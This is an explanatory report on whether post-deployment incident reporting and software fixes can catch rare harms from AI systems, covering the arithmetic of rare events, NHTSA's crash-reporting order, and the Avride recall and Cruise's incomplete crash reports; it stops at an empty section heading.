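# Learning from deployed fleets: whether incident reports and software fixes can catch rare harms from AI

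## How deploy-then-fix oversight works and what it needs to catch a rare harm

In deploy-then-fix oversight, a developer releases a system, the developer and a regulator watch it in use, and the developer corrects the faults that appear. Robotaxi companies work this way when they revise their software after a car meets a situation nobody planned for. So do medical device makers, and AI companies that release language models in successive versions and adjust each one after seeing how the public uses it. The regulator mostly collects reports of harm, looks for patterns in them and, where it has the power, demands a correction.

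The alternative to deploy-then-fix is to prove a system safe before release. New medicines come closest to this, since a company must run clinical trials and satisfy a regulator before selling a drug. No field relies on one approach alone. Drug trials are too small to reveal the rarest side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports for years after approval, and robotaxi companies test their cars before carrying passengers. The approaches differ in how much they rely on evidence gathered before release. Under deploy-then-fix, a system goes into use before anyone knows what rare failures it has, and those failures have to be discovered through the experience of users and bystanders.

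Driving has the most elaborate form of deploy-then-fix oversight, so its main terms are defined here. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, at least within set conditions. The term covers Levels 3 to 5 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise at all times. A fleet is all the copies of a system in use, such as one company's robotaxis. A recall is the legal process by which a manufacturer declares a safety defect and remedies it. The remedy may be an over-the-air update, a software change that the manufacturer sends to every vehicle remotely.

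### The case for releasing first

Proving that driverless cars are safe before release takes an impractical amount of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its reliability on deaths and injuries. That would have taken the test fleets of the time tens and sometimes hundreds of years. Meeting existing rules did not prove safety either. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that US federal vehicle standards did not address automated driving, so a car could satisfy all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall".

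Testing also tends to find what testers thought to look for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of failure that assessments before release cannot anticipate: behaviour that emerges only in use, deliberate attacks, and uses the developer never had in mind. A reporting system can instead define an incident by its result, such as an injury, damaged property or lost money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators then learn about new dangers without listing every possible harm in advance.

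A software fix can reach every copy in a fleet, whereas a human driver who learns from a near-collision improves only their own driving. But the fault is also in every copy, so the whole fleet is exposed to it until someone finds it.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) estimates how many more lives could be saved by introducing the cars early than by waiting until they are nearly perfect. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save about 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future they examined, and over the near term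 in most of them.

The model's result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the cars in the early scenario are already safer than human drivers on the day they go on sale, and Kalra conceded that nobody had an accepted method for establishing that. The second is how fast the cars improve. The modellers based this on the fact that machine learning gets better with more varied miles, but the model does not show that a fleet in use will reveal its faults or that its maker will remove them. Kalra thought the right moment to introduce the cars lay somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous-vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

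These problems don't defeat the case for early release, but they make it depend on how well the oversight process detects and corrects harms in practice.

### From a harm to a working fix

That machinery is a chain of steps, and different people perform them.

Somebody first has to notice the harm. A pedestrian under a car is obvious, but people can easily miss a slightly wrong dose from an infusion pump when the patient was already very ill. Automated monitoring helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The provider may not see harms at all if they are spread thinly over many users.

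Whoever notices the harm must then suspect that the system caused it. In medicine, people can get this wrong in both directions. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of insulin, which doctors often prescribe late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. A careless reader of the data would blame the insulin for the heart attacks. Conversely, a doctor can attribute a real injury from a drug or device to the illness. A crash with Level 2 driver assistance raises a similar difficulty, because a human was supposed to be in charge and may take the blame.

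The next step is to report the harm, which most health professionals say they favor. In a survey of US doctors, *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, 67 percent said they would be likely to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a harm that was probably due to a drug or device. Only 49 percent expected the same of the average colleague, which may better reflect what doctors actually do. The most common reasons for not reporting were not knowing how and not having time; more than half also named not knowing that they should. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 studies of health professionals and found that 94 percent agreed that reporting device harms makes patients safer, while 17 percent had ever reported one. All but one of the studies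 came from India, and some of those who had never reported a device harm had presumably never encountered one, so the gap between belief and conduct is smaller than those two numbers suggest, though still wide. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* identifies two further obstacles, fear of blame and doubt that a report achieves anything.

The reports must then form a pattern that a regulator can see. Large databases receive too many reports for anyone to read each one closely, so analysts use software to flag any product for which one kind of harm is reported unusually often. They must choose how many reports are needed to raise a flag. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), a low threshold overwhelms reviewers with false alarms, while a high one delays or prevents the discovery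 of a real harm. European drug regulators long used a minimum of three reports and later raised it to five. Grundmark, Holmberg and colleagues tested both thresholds on four drugs in *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* (2014). The five-report minimum cut the number of flags by 14 to 36 percent, but it also removed between a third and 70 percent of the flags that pointed to possible new side effects and deserved a closer look.

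Someone also has to investigate each flag. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the responsible US agency billions of dollars over ten years.

The last step is correction. Engineers must find the cause and change the system without breaking something else. The new version must then reach every copy, and someone must check that the harm has stopped. US law on vehicle defects provides for this check. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can open a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. An over-the-air update shortens installation, sometimes from years to days, but doesn't speed up the steps before it.

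The share of harms that reaches the regulator is the product of the success rates at each step. Suppose people notice 90 percent of the harms a system causes, connect half of those to the system, and report a fifth of the ones they connect. The regulator then hears of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9 percent. Noticing every harm would raise this only to 10 percent, whereas doubling the reporting rate would raise it to 18 percent. If nobody suspects the system, the regulator hears of no harms, however well the other steps work. Later steps also limit the result, since a flawless repair that reaches 60 percent of the fleet leaves the other 40 percent as dangerous as before.

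### The arithmetic of rare events

How long the chain takes to produce a warning depends on exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven, patients treated or questions answered. A rate of harm is the number of harms divided by exposure, but exposure is often unknown. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, a study of a contraceptive implant based on reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, could not calculate a rate of harm because the number of women with the implant was unknown.

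Where the exposure is known, the mathematics is short. Let r be the rate of harm per use and n the number of uses. The expected number of harms is rn. If harms occur independently of each other and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is exp(−rn), so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − exp(−rn).

If a harm happens on average once in 10 million uses, a trial of one million uses has about a 10 percent chance of showing it even once. After 10 million uses the chance is 63 percent, which still leaves more than a one-in-three chance that the harm has not appeared. It takes 30 million uses to reach 95 percent.

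The same formula puts an upper limit on the rate of harm when none has been recorded. If n uses have produced no harm, the 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance. Setting exp(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show by a clean record that a car kills no more than one person per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for human drivers, its maker needs 300 million miles without a death. This calculation is the source of the "hundreds of millions" in *Driving to Safety*. If a death occurs along the way, the required mileage rises.

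A clean record can therefore look reassuring while ruling out very little. In an example from Hammad and colleagues, a company follows 6,000 patients for six months, or 3,000 patient-years, and sees no liver failure. The upper bound on the rate is one case per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure normally strikes one person in 100,000 a year, the trial has ruled out only risks more than a hundred times the normal one, so a drug that multiplied the risk by fifty could pass.

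Watching a fleet is attractive because a system gets far more use after release than before it. But regulators see only the harms that people report. If the true rate of harm is r per use and people report a share p of the harms, reports arrive at a rate of pr per use, and n uses without a report put the upper bound on r at 3/(pn). If one harm in ten is reported, that bound is ten times as high as it would be if every harm were reported.

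Suppose a system causes a serious harm once in 10 million uses, the public uses it 20 million times a month, 10 percent of harms are reported, and it takes three reports to raise a signal. The system then causes two harms a month, which lead to an average of 0.2 reports. Three reports take 15 months on average, and by then about 30 people have been harmed. The two assumptions about reporting have some basis in drug safety. Analysts there multiply known cases by up to ten to allow for missing reports, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. Three reports remain a common minimum for a signal, as in *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase*, a study of a drug for a rare inherited disease.

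Fifteen months is only the average. One time in twenty the third report arrives within about four months, and one time in twenty it takes more than 31. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives this:

| Change to the example | Average wait for the signal | Harms by then |
|---|---|---|
| None (10% reported, three reports needed) | 15 months | 30 |
| Half of all harms reported | 3 months | 6 |
| 4% of harms reported | 37.5 months | 75 |
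| Five reports needed | 25 months | 50 |
| Ten times as much use | 1.5 months | 30 |

The last row is surprising because a bigger fleet brings the signal sooner but doesn't reduce the average number of harms before it. That average is the number of reports needed divided by the share of harms reported, so it is 3 / 0.1 = 30 regardless of the harm rate or exposure. A bigger fleet also causes more harm after the signal, while engineers prepare the fix. If that takes six months, the original fleet causes another 12 harms and the larger one another 120.

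Thirty cases of a mild rash may be acceptable for a useful product, but thirty deaths are far more serious. Deploy-then-fix oversight can't help with a harm that could kill thousands of people at once, because even one such event is too many.

The example is also generous in assuming that three reports stand out. They will if the harm is so strange that nobody would otherwise expect it. But if users already send in 20 similar-looking reports a month from other causes, an extra 0.2 a month is a 1 percent rise, which no analyst will notice.

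When harms are rare, counting near misses provides evidence sooner because they happen more often. This works only to the extent that the near misses have the same causes as the harms. Older high-risk industries collect near-miss reports systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Missing reports and unrepresentative records

The share p in these formulas reflects underreporting, the gap between the harms that occur and those that reach the body meant to collect them. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives an estimate from Britain that doctors and others formally reported 10 percent or less of all adverse reactions to medicines. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Of 674 Canadian episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches, 4 percent reached the national monitoring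 programme. But at one Australian centre, about 72 percent of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file.

So there is no standard figure for correcting the counts. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that the share of reactions reported may differ between serious and minor reactions and from one drug to the next. The share can also change over time. Publicity and lawsuits prompt more reports. Some researchers have found that reports rise for about two years after a drug's launch and then fall, though a study of 62 drugs found no such pattern for most of them. A legal duty to report helps less than it should because compliance can be low, as Bommasani and colleagues point out for mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving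 or Level 2 assistance, tests whether a duty works better on a few large firms than on thousands of busy clinicians.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the recorded events or conditions are not typical of those that matter. Underreporting causes one when some harms are more likely to be recorded than others. Even when every harm is recorded, a selection effect can arise from the conditions in which the fleet operates. Robotaxis drive only within their operating domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and hours they were designed for. Suppose a fleet covers 100 million miles without a certain kind of crash, and 0.1% of those miles were in heavy snow. By the rule of three, the overall rate of that crash is below one per 33 million miles. But the fleet drove only 100,000 miles in heavy snow, so the record can only show that the rate in those conditions is below one per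 33,000 miles.

More exposure gives a more exact estimate of pr, the rate of reports, but it does not separate p from r. A harm that occurs once in 10 million uses, with a tenth of cases reported, produces reports at the same rate as one that occurs once in 100 million uses with every case reported. Reports alone cannot distinguish the two, however many years they are collected.

Survey research has a case of the same failure. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng studied what Americans told pollsters about voting for Donald Trump. Trump voters were very slightly less likely than others to have their preference show up in the data. Because of this, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of the electorate, would have been no more accurate than answers from a random sample of about 400. Meng's summary is "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *Unrepresentative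 big surveys* (2021) quotes a critic's fair correction that a smaller survey of the same kind would be just as biased. A larger survey makes people more confident in the wrong number because the margin of error around it shrinks.

A modest study can estimate p by finding every harm in a known amount of use, say by going through all the records of a few hospitals, and then checking how many of those harms reached the regulator. No quantity of incoming reports can supply that estimate. A small, careful sample can be more accurate than a much larger one. During the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, two very large American surveys gave biased estimates of how many people had received a vaccine, while a poll of just 1,000 came close to the official count, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The smaller poll's organizers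 had taken care over who was in the sample, and had supplied tablets to people without internet access.

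## The US crash-reporting order for automated driving

NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order on 29 June 2021, after crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 assistance had killed and seriously injured people. A US agency that wants to collect information from companies must normally take public comments for 60 days, then for another 30, and get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In its *Request for Emergency Processing of Information Collection Request* (2021), NHTSA asked OMB to decide within one business day, arguing that waiting would probably lead to public harm.

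Carmakers were already sending NHTSA early-warning reports about all kinds of possible defects. The agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its case to OMB for keeping the order, explains why these reports were of little use for automated driving. They arrive only four times a year, and they include a death only if someone has already claimed that a defect played a part. Small manufacturers don't have to report injuries, and a company that operates robotaxis without making them doesn't have to report at all. The reports also don't identify which vehicles had an automated system, so an analyst could not pick out the relevant crashes.

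The order requires a company to report a qualifying crash even if nobody suspects the software, and NHTSA looks for patterns afterwards. The early-warning rules, by contrast, require a report only after somebody has blamed the vehicle.

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it. It covered 108 companies at the start, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*, and it covered 106 in 2026. They include vehicle makers, suppliers of driving software and operators of ADS fleets. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

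### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in the United States and depends on the definitions of "crash", "engaged" and "notice".

The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated vehicle doesn't have to touch anything, so the definition covers a case where a robotaxi swerves and allegedly causes another driver to hit a wall.

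The system counts as engaged if it was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A driver's failed attempt to switch it on also counts. Without such a window, a crash would not be recorded if the system handed control back two seconds before impact. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the time a handover takes and for confusion about who was driving.

Notice means any information about a crash, from any source and in any form, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report the crash even if it has not verified the allegation or disagrees with it. But it does not have to look for crashes, or gather more facts about one it has reported.

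The seriousness of the crash sets the deadline. The most serious crashes require a report within five calendar days of notice. Lesser ADS crashes go into a report due on the 15th of the following month. The 2025 amendment changed several of these rules:

| What happened in the crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital | One day, ADS and Level 2 | Five days, ADS and Level 2 |
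| Pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user | One day if the crash involved one | Five days if a vehicle hit one |
| An air bag deployed | Five days, ADS and Level 2 | Five days, ADS and Level 2 |
| A vehicle needed towing | Five days, ADS and Level 2 | Five days, ADS only |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Monthly, ADS only | Monthly, ADS only |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | Monthly, ADS only | Monthly, ADS only, if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

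The injury, air bag deployment or tow can involve any vehicle in the crash. A Level 2 crash that leaves a car undriveable no longer has to be reported unless an air bag opens, someone goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or other unprotected road user.

The amendment also cut paperwork. Companies no longer have to send a routine update within ten days; they send one only when they learn something new about certain facts. Usually only one company has to report each crash, where previously the carmaker, the software developer and the operator might all have done so. A company with nothing to report no longer has to confirm that each month, so an outsider can no longer tell a company that had no crashes from one that forgot to report them.

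A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series. At the full daily penalty, a company would reach the maximum after a total of about 5,000 days of violations, for instance with 50 reports that were each 100 days late.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the written narrative of the crash. To hide part of a narrative, a company must bracket the exact words and send a supporting request. The agency withholds the bracketed words until its chief counsel rules on the request. NHTSA still sees the full reports, so the redactions mainly hinder outside researchers. They need these fields to judge a software fix, since the version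 shows whether a vehicle had the fix and the narrative shows whether the old fault came back. Tesla has redacted narratives and filed some reports late.

### Why NHTSA loosened the rules, and what they cost

The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, though NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Companies had also complained that reports written within a day contained more mistakes. NHTSA said that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, before they file the form. A five-day deadline therefore seems to lose little, at least where the company is willing to do that.

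NHTSA narrowed the rule on minor damage for a different reason. Many of the old reports described a stationary robotaxi that another driver had bumped into. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its reply to public comments, NHTSA judged from thousands of reports that such "fender benders" seldom give it anything to act on. It conceded that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still. A car that stops for no reason in a traffic lane risks being hit from behind, and the operator no longer has to report the crash if the damage is slight. NHTSA answered that it still receives reports of the worse crashes of this type, those involving an injury or an air bag deployment.

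NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the amended order, down from 31,319. Paperwork that the amendment abolished accounts for 5,639 hours of the reduction. The agency's new estimate includes two hours for each of 9,574 reports, of which 3,704 are first reports of Level 2 crashes, 5,425 are first reports of ADS crashes and the rest are updates. NHTSA puts the labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 for the average company.

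The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and autonomous-vehicle developers, told NHTSA that its estimate of the hours counts the wrong thing, because members have to check every crash they hear about to find out whether it is reportable. Under the early-warning rules alone, the industry sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022, though not all of them involved vehicles with driver assistance. The objection is fair. Checking each one for half an hour would add 9,000 hours to the agency's total, bringing it to 28,000, and the order's definition of notice covers more crashes than the early-warning rules do. But 28,000 hours is the work of about 14 full-time employees, across an industry that sells around 16 million vehicles a year in the United States.

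### The 2026 renewal

The order lasts three years from April 2025. It also needs OMB's approval, because under the Paperwork Reduction Act nobody has to answer a federal demand for information that lacks a valid OMB number. OMB had last approved the collection in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA asked for public comments on a renewal in March 2026 and received 14, most of them supportive. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, was among the supporters.

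The carmakers' alliance opposed continuing the order in its current form. It wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from it because the driver remains in charge, and argued that early-warning reports and owners' complaints would still reveal any defects. That argument is weak as long as early-warning reports don't identify cars with Level 2 systems. Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, and the alliance argued more convincingly that such a broad reporting duty should go through the ordinary process for making regulations. It also asked for deadlines in business days and an engagement window of five seconds, which an international regulation on driver assistance already uses.

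Consumer Reports (2026), the nonprofit that tests consumer products, supported the renewal but thought the order too lenient. It objected to keeping crash narratives secret, arguing that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely if ever count as confidential. It also objected that manufacturers only have to report crashes they have notice of, since one that doesn't collect crash data from its cars may not learn of a crash.

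Consumer Reports cited two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents, found that Ford was receiving data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data link to send information about crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. The five-day reporting deadline did not help in either case, because the five days begin only when the company learns of a crash. Consumer Reports proposed requiring companies that are technically able to monitor their vehicles to identify and report crashes.

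NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source, not just data sent by the car. This doesn't answer the objection, which was about companies that receive no information. On the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA itself warns that a company with good data links may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some makers hear of a crash only if the owner tells them and mentions that the system was on. So the share of harms reported varies between companies, and a company can lower the share it reports by choosing not to collect crash data.

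NHTSA kept the order unchanged. It answered that the Level 2 reports had informed "numerous" investigations but gave no count. In late May 2026, it sent OMB its request for three more years.

NHTSA had announced that it would propose a permanent regulation, and its later notice to OMB described the regulation as still being planned. According to the law firm Honigman, the agency said the proposal might cover more kinds of incidents and require companies to disclose how many vehicles they had deployed and how far those vehicles had driven.

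### How the order worked on Avride

Avride develops automated driving software and runs a fleet of about 200 cars in Texas. It began carrying members of the public in Dallas through the Uber app in December 2025, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Over the next few months it sent NHTSA a series of crash reports.

On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's cars. *ODI Resume* (2026), the opening document from the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all of which investigators had watched on video. The cars changed lanes into vehicles beside them, failed to slow for traffic ahead, and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. The agency suspected "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". One person allegedly suffered a minor injury.

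Investigators learned of all 16 crashes through the order. The document lists no owner complaints or early-warning reports. Customers could hardly have complained as owners, since Avride owns all its cars and has never sold the system, which is also why a robotaxi fleet needs another reporting channel. The low reporting thresholds for ADS crashes also mattered, because a scheme that collected only injury reports would have given NHTSA a single case.

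In August Avride declared a recall of 223 vehicles. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the legal notice of the defect, explains that the software could move a car sideways into the next lane without yielding or leaving a safe distance, sometimes too suddenly for the employee at the wheel to prevent a collision. The dates in it run as follows:

- **December 2025 to April 2026:** Avride reports the crashes. It counts 21 incidents, where NHTSA's opening document counts 16.
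- **5 January to 26 March:** it releases three software updates that restrict lane changes and other sideways movements.
- **27 April:** the last of these updates has reached the whole fleet.
- **6 May:** NHTSA opens its investigation.
- **26 June:** NHTSA sends detailed questions, and Avride begins a review of the incidents.
- **13 August:** Avride's safety board decides that the fault, as it existed before the updates, calls for a recall.
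- **19 August:** Avride files the recall. A further update, which warns the employee of an impending sideways collision, is on its way to the fleet.

Avride's engineers had finished the main repair nine days before the investigation began, so the recall did not prompt it. Avride may have acted partly because it knew that NHTSA was reading its crash reports, but the recall notice gives no evidence of this. The investigation clearly made Avride review its crashes together and put the defect on the public record. The extra warning to employees also came after the investigation opened.

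Avride states that the updates resolved the problem, but its notice gives no crash rate from before or after them, so it is hard to tell whether they worked. The recall covers only sideways movements, while NHTSA's investigation also concerned cars that failed to slow for vehicles ahead or struck objects in their own lane.

This case was an easy test of whether incident reports can catch rare harms. Some 200 cars had sixteen crashes in about five months, or one for every 12 or 13 vehicles. The cars were recording video, the company knew about each collision, and many of the collisions looked alike. A fault that appears once in tens of millions of miles would not produce such an obvious cluster.

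### What the order leaves out

When the investigation became public, Avride said its incidents had steadily declined relative to the miles it drove, according to The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents. Nobody could check this from the crash reports, because the order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel.

That rules out comparing companies. Suppose one operator reports 40 crashes and another reports 20. If the first drove 10 million miles and the second 1 million, the second crashed five times as often per mile. NHTSA warns on its web page for the data against comparing the raw counts for this reason, and because companies differ in where they drive and how much they know about their own crashes.

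NHTSA defends the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding safety defects, and says it is not currently meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency argues that asking every company for mileage would change the programme's focus and add to the reporting burden, and that investigators can request the figures once they open a case.

The defence holds for a case like Avride's, because nobody needs to know the mileage to see that a car should not merge into the vehicle next to it. But a subtler defect may show only as a rise in ordinary-looking crashes, and then mileage matters even for early warning. If a company's reports rise from 10 a month to 20, it may have doubled its driving or released worse software. An investigator could find out which by asking for the mileage, but would have to become suspicious first, and the missing mileage makes that less likely.

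NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, or of cases where the automation avoided an impact, because of the extra burden. Companies do keep such records. Avride used its own data on near misses and on when the system had disengaged in the review that led to its recall. Regulators have no routine access to such data.

The order has another gap because its definition of a crash requires an impact. If a robotaxi runs a red light, drives through a closed lane or blocks a fire engine, its operator doesn't have to report it under the order unless a collision follows. Several of the best-known robotaxi failures of 2026 were of this kind. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes how Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and came under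 scrutiny because its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. NHTSA can investigate such behaviour, but it has to learn of it some other way, such as through complaints or the press.

In July 2026 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, announced plans for a separate regulation on how automated vehicles behave. It would define "behavioral competencies" and set tests for them, and Morrison hoped to finish it before the end of President Trump's term. The tests would examine a vehicle's skills but would not measure how often vehicles already on the road break traffic law without hitting anything.

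## Crashes reported late, in part or not at all: Cruise and Tesla

The crash-reporting order depends on companies to notice their crashes and describe them fully. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) largely owned, knew about the worst crash in its history within minutes but omitted the most important part from its report. Tesla's failures were mostly problems with its data, since it learned of some crashes late and its cars' automatic reports missed others.

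### A pedestrian under a robotaxi

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour. The software had wrongly classed the impact as a side collision and had not detected that someone was under the car.

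The fullest account of the next hours comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, commissioned by Cruise and GM. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in the company's chat that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian beneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting that covered the dragging, and by 6:28 staff had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed it. Senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 and decided to leave the company's public statement as it was. Early news stories had blamed Cruise without mentioning the Nissan, and the executives were preoccupied with correcting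 them. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman.

### What Cruise told each authority

Cruise briefed several public bodies on 3 October. They included the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars.

| Contact on 3 October | What Cruise provided | What the officials learned of the dragging |
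|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | The full video, over a poor connection | Cruise didn't mention it |
| NHTSA meeting, 10:30 a.m. | A video that cut out before the car moved again | Cruise didn't mention it |
| DMV meeting, 11:30 a.m. | A video; the two sides dispute which one | Cruise didn't mention it |
| CPUC phone call, about 12:30 p.m. | A spoken summary | Cruise didn't mention it |
| Upload to NHTSA, 1:40 p.m. | The full video | The video showed it |
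| Written report to NHTSA, 2:37 p.m. | The narrative that the order requires | The narrative left it out |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, without technical trouble | They noticed it, asked, and Cruise confirmed it |

Cruise's staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and the team prepared an answer about it. Because the video connection failed, nobody at NHTSA asked about the movement, and Cruise's staff didn't mention it. City officials who had a clear view of the whole video noticed the movement and had Cruise replay it as many as half a dozen times.

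The DMV and Cruise still disagree about whether Cruise showed the full video at their meeting. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California DMV stated that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. CalMatters (2023) reported that Cruise said it had played the complete video several times, but that the California Highway Patrol, whose officers also attended, backed the DMV. Most of the Cruise employees interviewed by the law firm Quinn Emanuel remembered the full video playing, with interruptions, while one shared the DMV's recollection. An examination of the presenter's computer did not resolve the disagreement. Quinn Emanuel considered it irrelevant because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud whichever video it played.

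The written report is harder to excuse, because it didn't depend on a connection. The order's form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the narrative and sent it for review to colleagues, including two lawyers who did know. They edited it to say that the Nissan "deflected" the woman instead of "launching" her, but did not add the dragging. A week later the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news for the ten-day update. One answered no, meaning only that he had heard nothing about the woman's condition. The paralegal then told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise finally described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

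### How the omission came to light

NHTSA had the full video before it had the incomplete report, so the omission barely delayed the federal investigators. The DMV waited longer, and learned of the second movement from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. On 6 October *Forbes* published a city politician's statement that the car had dragged the woman, apparently the first public report of the dragging. The DMV then asked Cruise for the footage and received the version it wanted on 13 October.

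NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. It based the investigation on two crashes reported under the order and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The crosswalk incidents involved no collision, so the order did not require Cruise to report them.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Its grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations in every city.

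On 3 October, Cruise's engineers raised the possibility of grounding the fleet until they could write a quick fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. If the DMV had understood that day what had happened, it might have grounded the California fleet three weeks earlier than it did.

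### A rare fault that one crash exposed

Vogt was right that the event was rare. After engineers spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated in the chronology filed with its recall that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven a little over 5 million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles was between about 5 and 39 percent.

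A regulator who needed several similar reports before acting would have waited a very long time. But driving off with a person beneath the car is so obviously wrong that one report is enough, provided it includes that fact. Cruise's first two reports described only a crash that another driver had caused and that the robotaxi had tried to avoid. An analyst with no other information could reasonably have moved on, and the next such crash might not have happened until the fleet had driven two to twenty times its total mileage to date.

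In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It said the new version would have kept the car still on 2 October, and it promised to install the update before any car drove without a human again. Driving could hardly confirm the repair, because by the rule of three a fleet would need 30 million miles without a repeat to show that the rate had fallen below one per 10 million miles. Cruise had to rely on simulation and tests, which are reasonable when engineers understand the cause of a fault.

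### The penalties and the question of intent

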